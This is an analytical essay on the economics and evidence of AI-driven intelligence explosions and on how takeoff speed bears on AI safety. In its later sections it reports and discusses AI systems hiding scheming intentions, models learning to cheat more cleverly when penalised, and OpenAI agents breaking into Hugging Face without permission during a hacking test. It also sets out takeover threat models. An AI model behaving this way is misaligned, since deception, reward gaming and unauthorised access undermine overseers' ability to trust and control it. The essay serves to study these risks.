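Yudkowsky was nearly right about fixed hardware, since growth stays steady only if *r* is exactly 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this case a knife-edge. But if *r* is only slightly above 1, the explosion starts very slowly. If *r* is 1.1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the second still takes more than 11, and the software has to improve about 100-billion-fold before progress is ten times as fast. The software would probably reach some physical limit first.

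Hardware isn't fixed either. Suppose the computing power available for running AI researchers grows at a rate *n*. Research effort then grows at *n* plus the growth rate of the software, *g*. In the long run software grows *r* times as fast as effort, so

*g* = *r*(*g* + *n*), which gives *g* = *rn*/(1 − *r*)

If human researchers did the work and their number grew at the same rate *n*, software would grow at only *rn*. Automation therefore multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 0.5, about 3.3 when it is 0.7 and 10 when it is 0.9. With computing power doubling every year and *r* at 0.7, software's yearly improvement would rise from 1.6-fold to fivefold. The rise would be gradual, taking a little over four years to reach 90 per cent of the new rate.

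This falls between flat and explosive, and it doesn't depend on an improbable coincidence, because any *r* moderately below 1 gives a similar result. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper allowed for a middle case, "intelligence combustion", but he placed it just above the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction. When hardware is growing, it also occurs below that threshold.

An *r* below 1 does not rule out a sudden takeoff, because automation could suddenly make the research workforce much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. AI models used about 500,000 tokens for each research task that would take a person a working day, so the same computers could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes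 that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present models.

Take a much more cautious case, in which automation makes research effort ten times as large overnight, hardware is fixed and *r* is 0.7. Progress slows from then on, and after three years it is back to the old pace of one doubling a year. In those three years the software improves about 200-fold, compared with eightfold at the old pace. People living through this would see an explosion, even though the feedback was too weak to sustain one. If AI took over the research gradually, the burst would be less sudden.

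Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth to infinity is harder to achieve than economists' models suggest, because it requires the generation time (the time each pass through the feedback loop takes) to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose instead that every generation takes three months, but the first doubles the software's efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. The software's efficiency grows about a thousandfold in the first year and almost 70-billion-fold in two, but it never becomes infinite. The difference matters mathematically, but growth this fast would be almost as alarming.

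### How large is *r*?

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The figures Eth and Davidson collected for software efficiency varied widely. The computing power needed to train a program to a given standard had halved every 16 months for image recognition, every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models the best estimate was eight months, with a range of five to 14. The cost of running a language model of given ability had halved every 3.6 months, but some of that drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency and concluded that it had probably grown faster than research effort, which would put *r* above 1.

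Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made more formal estimates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, their central values for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last excludes a fizzle. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas the subfield used.

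Chan and colleagues averaged these results to work out how fast progress could become. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This estimate depends both on *r* and on how much adding researchers speeds up progress. In the averaged figures, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is surprising, since people in a larger workforce duplicate one another's work more often. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months if doubling the workforce only doubled the pace, and 32 months if it made progress only 1.6 times as fast. These are still short times, so the more important uncertainty is whether *r* is above 1 at all.

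Cunningham and colleagues use a value of exactly 1. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research inputs triple too. But they also list other estimates of algorithmic progress, and each implies a different *r*:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | *r* if research inputs triple each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
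| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 |

These estimates range from a quick fizzle to a rapid explosion. The two that cover all stages are more relevant to a takeoff, and both are above 1. However, all these estimates come from years when developers' computing power grew very quickly. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the apparent progress in software may have needed that growth. If so, *r* would be lower with fixed hardware.

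### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of computers?

AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold and the number of chips stayed the same, many researchers would have to wait to run their experiments.

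If doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises effective research effort by only 41 per cent, then *r*, measured for all research inputs together, has to exceed 2 rather than 1 before progress accelerates. Only the highest estimate in the table is above 2.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well labour can replace computing power from how the leading AI companies had responded to changes in the relative prices of the two. One version of the analysis suggested that labour can replace computing power quite easily. The other, which allowed for the possibility that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, suggested that it can hardly do so at all. In that case a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu,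 describe the findings as inconclusive.

More efficient software may not solve the problem. If a new algorithm cuts the compute needed for training to a tenth, a developer can run ten times as many experiments of a given size on the same chips. But the developer can also train a final model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute, and if experiments have to grow in proportion, the same chips can run only as many as before. The most promising way around this is to learn from much smaller experiments. Developers already use small training runs to predict the results of large ones, and a huge AI workforce might improve these predictions, though nobody knows by how much.

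Progress in algorithms may also depend on growth in computing power. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that recent improvements save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough computing power to take advantage of them. In that case, if developers stopped adding chips, AI would soon stop improving, however many researchers worked on it. But they also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them. Researchers who knew the hardware was fixed would look for other methods, so progress might continue.

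Over a longer period, AI could also help make more hardware. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes three feedback loops, which run through better AI software, better chip designs and the production of more chips. Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model simulates a related economic loop, in which automation raises output and investors put some of the gains into more computing power. In a theoretical result from 2026, Chan and colleagues report that fast enough automation of both hardware and software research could produce explosive growth even if some tasks remain hard to automate. These loops are slower than the software loop because new chips require factories that take years to build, so they would give other companies and governments more time to respond. They are also the main reason to doubt that a shortage of computing power would hold AI back permanently.

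### Training time, data and low-hanging fruit

Training a leading model can take three months or more, so if every improvement required a new training run, the generation time in Ord's analysis could not fall towards zero. But developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence about how far either approach can go.

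Data may matter more for the kind of takeoff. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer checks the answers immediately. This is partly true of AI research, since an AI can change a training program and see whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration from a broad one. In a narrow acceleration, AI improves quickly at designing better algorithms and at similar work with checkable results, but improves little at most other jobs. The feedback loop can sustain itself on these narrow skills alone. World output might then hardly change during a very fast takeoff in AI research, much as Yudkowsky expected, though for a different reason. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from far less data, which would make the acceleration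 broad.

Even in AI research, gains could come in spurts. Suppose a training run has two parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part almost free, the whole run still costs at least half as much as before. Similarly, if a program uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that figure.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps people pick apples. It may quickly strip the lower branches, where the easy improvements are, and leave the rest to people. METR, where Cunningham works, tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each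 1 per cent improvement took people about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models a version that people had already optimised heavily and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4 per cent. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions so far. This suggests that AI still had trouble finding the harder improvements in mid-2026, at least on one small model.

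How far an explosion could go before it met a hard limit is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, concluded that one would probably fit more than three years of progress, but probably not more than ten, into a single year. They estimated the limits of software efficiency from interviews in which people guessed how far it could exceed the human brain's. In a forum discussion of the paper, one of the two agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed, and that they should have put more probability on really dramatic explosions. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, note that such growth normally bends into an S-shaped curve long before it becomes infinite, but they say the point at which AI research will start to slow down is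 unknown.

### Is the feedback strong enough now?

Estimates of *r* describe what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the feedback can already sustain itself while people are doing much of the work. They multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1
- the rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, for which they have almost no direct evidence
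- the number of points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5

Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's researchers would have needed to become about 15 per cent more productive when they switched to it.

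AI is probably not yet speeding up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and in spring 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no speed-up, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high and conclude that the acceleration is not yet self-sustaining.

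The conclusion depends on their choice of 1 for the return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent:

| Productivity gain over the 16 points | Gain per point | Enough if algorithms improve threefold a year? | Enough if they improve tenfold a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | No | Yes |
| 2-fold | 4% | No | No |
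| 1.4-fold | 2% | No | No |

Self-sustaining acceleration probably hasn't begun, because it would require both the fastest estimate of algorithmic progress and the most generous estimate of productivity to be correct. But the productivity gains are averages over more than a year, and they may hide a recent rise. For example, if researchers' productivity had risen from two to four times its original level during the last four points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent a point.

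Spending offers a rough check. In the same model, the gain per point equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3 that the economists derived from older studies. To reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No company publishes this share, though it is clearly rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That would pay for four hours of work at the $150 an hour METR assumed for people in the speedrun. Willison guessed that a steep rise in late July came when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra.

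In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill called their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not think the evidence for any of the bottlenecks was overwhelming, and they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Who measured what

Most of the evidence on AI's part in AI research comes from the companies that sell it:

| Finding | Whose data | Who made the judgement |
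|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic's own models |
| AI makes Anthropic's staff 4 times as productive | Anthropic | The staff themselves |
| AI makes technical workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive | METR survey | The workers themselves |
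| AI made experienced programmers slower in early 2025 | METR trial | METR, by timing them |
| Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Anthropic | METR |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying snippets out of chatbots to using agents that edit whole files on their own. But AI can write a large share of the code without contributing as much to progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code each day as in 2024, while its staff estimated only a fourfold gain in productivity. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast is lower still.

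The 26 per cent figure comes closer to measuring research, because it counts work that Claude did with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, it was up from 1 per cent in March. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, all the work would get done about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with the other 74 per cent, so the total effect could be larger.

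METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where AI was allowed, yet believed that it had saved them time. The trial tested tools that are now well over a year old, so it is weak evidence about the effect of current agents.

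OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The measurement was OpenAI's own. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed a person to step in. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. The writer Ramez Naam interpreted the company's results on real research tasks as flat.

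METR's estimate for Anthropic is the best recent evidence that research has sped up, because outsiders made it, but it doesn't show why. Anthropic also had more staff and more chips, and its models may have become larger. Even if AI caused all of the change, *r* could still be below 1 with an index rising 1.9 times as fast, because with growing hardware, an *r* of 0.7 would eventually make software progress 3.3 times as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that current evaluations measure parts of the feedback loop, but none measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of the research that follows.

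### When could AI take over the research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published a model of AI timelines and takeoff in December 2025. One of its milestones is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental work also moved about a year and a half earlier.

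Much of the change came from measurements. METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than the two had assumed, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need at 80 per cent reliability, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling every four months, that judgement alone moves the date forward by about six months.

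Automating coding would not by itself automate AI research. People might still have to decide which experiments were worth running, and the experiments would still need chips. Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, cite tentative extrapolations that AI will be able to complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They think full automation within the next few years is a possibility worth taking seriously, though they don't predict it.

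Other forecasters have been more cautious. In a small METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier questions. Anthropic's index measures something different, but if its models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, both estimates now look low.

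## Which conclusions about safety depend on takeoff speed?

In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff and was very worried about it, while Hanson expected a gradual one and was much less worried. For years afterwards, people often treated how fast takeoff would be and how worried to be as a single question. Those who expected a sudden takeoff tended to conclude that alignment would have to work on the first serious try, with little warning, and that a single project would decide the outcome. Those who expected a gradual takeoff tended to conclude that researchers could learn from mistakes with weaker systems while governments had time to respond. This second group worried mainly about competition among many developers.

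Thomas Larsen, a colleague of Kokotajlo's at the AI Futures Project, wishes people relied less on the terms "fast" and "slow" takeoff. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, he complains that the terms make it easy to assume other things without saying so, such as that a slow takeoff means people have become aware of the danger, or that it makes alignment much easier.

### A gradual takeoff can be early and short

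The word "slow" is easily misunderstood. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* describes its author's long-held assumption that it meant a takeoff that takes more calendar time. Christiano meant a smooth takeoff, which may well come sooner, because AI that is useful before it is very powerful can help develop its successors. If takeoff is sharp, developers get little of this help until near the end. The piece recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and predicts that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have more time than they do.

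This argument, like Christiano's slogan that slower takeoff means faster progress, assumes that nothing else differs. Someone who expects gradual progress because AI research is very hard should expect powerful AI to come later, so knowing that progress will be gradual isn't enough to predict when it will arrive.

Smoothness does not determine how long takeoff lasts, either. Suppose training the first AI that can transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ operations and training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴. At the recent growth rate of effective compute, developers would go from the first to the second in about six months without any jump.

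*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen, Scott Alexander and two colleagues published in April 2025, describes a takeoff of this kind in detail. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to help develop the next, and the scenario expresses the resulting speedup as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 around the beginning of 2027 and 10 by the middle of that year. During 2027, OpenBrain's AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks.

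No single discovery causes this, but the year's events would seem very sudden to anyone outside the company. The scenario was roughly the group's median guess when they wrote it, though they thought this last stage could plausibly take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. The scenario would almost certainly count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because world output would have grown at an ordinary rate over the four years before growth became explosive.

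### Does alignment have to work on the first try?

Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Foom was once an obvious reason to think so, because if an experimental program can within days become powerful enough to take over the world, its developers may never get to correct a mistake.

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares make the argument without relying on foom. They divide AI development into a period called Before, when AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing it, and a period called After, when it could do so if it wanted to. They argue that developers have to align AI Before and that the alignment has to hold After, however long the transition takes.

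Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. Bob may behave well there because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so you would learn little from the test about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to fool a weak AI into thinking it has a chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI that falls for this is not the kind they are worried about, and that an AI that has built a real weapon is in a different position from one that has only been told it has one. Researchers could also study an AI's internal workings, but they would then depend on a theory of AI minds that nobody had tested on a superintelligence. Even Newton's mechanics, which had an excellent record, failed at extreme speeds, and one of the few hints that it would was a small error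 in its predictions of Mercury's orbit.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, replied in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that there will be no clear line between Before and After. AI will pass human level at different skills at different times, and people will have AI to help them defend themselves and study alignment. He imagines a long series of AIs in which the early ones do an intern's work, later ones manage teams, and eventually one might be mayor of a town. Barak finds it highly unlikely that the last one would take everyone by surprise, because all the earlier ones would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other things. He expects increasingly large failures, so if people do lose control, he thinks it will be after missing many chances to learn.

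Yudkowsky answered, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." When another participant asked Barak whether AI could ever take over if it tried, he said that once AI models were deeply built into the world's infrastructure, they could cause damage up to human extinction if they all suddenly turned malicious. He therefore accepts that the dangerous situation will probably exist one day, but disputes how different it will be from the situations before it.

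The discussion also included an example in which gradual progress helps less than Barak expects. Suppose AIs above some level of ability X can reliably hide that they are scheming, and taking over requires a much higher level Y. Researchers can catch and study schemers only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. If Y is eight times X, getting from X to Y takes a year when ability doubles every four months, and three months when it doubles every month. A slower takeoff gives researchers more time to find ways of exposing hidden aims, but no more known schemers to practise on, because every AI between X and Y seems to behave well.

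The first-try argument does not depend on a sudden takeoff, though a sudden one makes it stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can fully test the last step in advance, but the chance that a method fails at that step depends partly on how big the step is. A method that has worked on twenty increasingly capable models deserves more trust than one that has worked on a single weak model, unless some of the twenty were already good at hiding misalignment.

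Many researchers now lean towards Barak's view. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought existing methods would be enough, as Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported. He argues that researchers can fail many times and still be all right, because progress has been extremely smooth and no new model will bring a decisive strategic advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agrees that safeguards can improve gradually alongside the models.

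But Leike also says researchers are still working "on easy mode", because present models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects a lot to start breaking down once they are. Dario Amodei, whose company's 2023 plan depended on learning from near-human systems, has written that problems are particularly likely when AI goes from less powerful than people to more powerful. It then has many more options, including hiding what it does.

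One reason to expect trouble is that developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, which works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Christiano, who helped invent this method, told reporters in October 2026 that it "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

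### Will there be warning signs?

Even Yudkowsky thought there might be warnings. In a September 2021 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, he thought an AI would more likely than not realize it could gain by taking over before it realized it should hide this. Its developers might then be able to watch it plotting for a while. He expected them to find some excuse for carrying on, perhaps after training away the visible signs and concluding that the training had worked.

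He was also pessimistic about governments. Covid had by then killed 600,000 Americans, he pointed out, and their institutions had changed very little.

Gradual progress can give an AI a reason to reveal its intentions early. One participant in the discussion of Barak's post suggested that an AI with only a 10 per cent chance of taking over might try anyway, because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. Another pointed out that this reason disappears if the AI would be just as content to let a successor take over, because it can then wait.

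There have now been some warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano (2026) argued in his Hinton Lectures that November (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) that the attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The attack did very little harm, as gradualists hoped would be true of the first accidents.

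Christiano also said in the lectures that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. This is uncomfortably close to what Yudkowsky predicted. A developer who sees less cheating after such training cannot easily tell whether the model has stopped or is cheating more cleverly.

How useful a warning is depends on how much time is left to act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare exponential growth to bacteria that double every hour and fill a dish at midnight. At six in the evening, the bacteria cover less than 2 per cent of the dish. The growth is smooth, but somebody who waits until the dish is a quarter full has two hours left. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with plenty of warnings, but a government that needs two years to pass a law would still be too late.

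### One project or many?

*AI 2027* also combines two dangers that people used to assign to different kinds of takeoff: competition pushes the leading developer to take risks, and nobody else has much say in the result. OpenBrain, the leader, is under constant pressure to hurry because its competitors are only three to nine months behind and a Chinese project steals one of its models. But once research is going ten times as fast, a six-month lead amounts to what would once have been five years of progress.

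Having many projects doesn't make alignment easier, either. A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay argued that in a sudden takeoff, a safe AI only has to stop people from building an unsafe one. In a gradual takeoff, it may have to compete with unsafe AIs already in use, and it could lose if making it safe had also made it less capable. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a plan to have several superintelligences police one another would still have to work the first time.

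By 2026 Christiano was more worried about theft. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel there was a good chance that a very powerful AI, or the methods for building it, would leak or be stolen while its developer was delaying release for safety reasons (summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). If so, even a developer that starts with a large lead can't count on having time to be careful.

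### Where the participants stand now

Yudkowsky and Soares still think it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed. But they write in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also in the book's supplement, that their case doesn't depend on this. It requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people.

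For them, speed mainly affects how long people can safely wait. Nobody knows whether AI has a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, or how close present models are to it, so they think people have to act soon. Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion even though he dropped a premise that was central to it in 2008.

Christiano has moved much further. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave a 15 per cent chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2040. According to Patel, in November 2026 Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down.

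Christiano had given his reasons in September, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. He thought AI might be able to do all AI research within several months to several years, according to Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could 'kill' most people*. Once it could, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than there had been since the transformer was introduced in 2017, as Raj reported in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. That progress would be more than 18 times as fast as the average since 2017. He called the evidence for such an explosion uncertain.

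None of this requires the missing insight that Christiano argued against in 2018. AI speeds up research a little, then a lot, as he said it would. Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, this is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. But the timing matters a great deal for Christiano's own test, which is whether world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Output is growing at about 3 per cent a year, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output soon began doubling within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling first. Christiano now gives substantial weight to a takeoff that he would have called fast.

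In 2021 he said alignment was nearly unrelated to takeoff speed, but in September 2026 he said that an intelligence explosion would make alignment harder. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and he thinks they should probably slow down now. Yudkowsky and Soares want developers to stop entirely, because they don't expect a slower approach to superintelligence to end any better.

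Kokotajlo also wants to slow AI development. His group's newer document, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a proposal rather than a forecast. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he argued that superintelligence is only a few years away on current trends, and that governments and companies should replace the race with about a decade of slower, more open development. Under his plan, people would have to bring about a gradual takeoff deliberately.

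The idea of an intelligence explosion has become much more respectable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published in September 2026, has 22 authors, including neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Its argument, like Christiano's, does not depend on a discontinuous jump.

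Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, come closest to the older view that paired gradual change with moderate concern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the methods improve quickly. They expect firms to test an AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a badly flawed system should fail early. They would prefer governments to make society more resilient instead of preparing for a superintelligence.

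Their argument is strong for an AI that can't do harm without somebody's permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't have permission, and OpenAI's researchers didn't know at the time what the agents were doing. Slow adoption by ordinary firms also does little to limit an AI company that uses its models for its own research.

Across a wider group of experts, opinions about speed and danger still go together. According to the summary of an October 2025 interview, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy...*, about AI companies' plans to rely on AI for safety work, Cotra sees a strong link between how dangerous people think AI is and how much they expect it to boost research. Whether someone expects smooth progress is now a much poorer guide to how worried they are. Garriga-Alonso and Kokotajlo both describe progress without a great jump, but Garriga-Alonso left the field because he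 thought the problem was nearly solved, while Kokotajlo wants to delay superintelligence by a decade.

It is also possible to expect superintelligence soon without despairing. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, thinks it could arrive within two or three years. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, he also thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, though nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.
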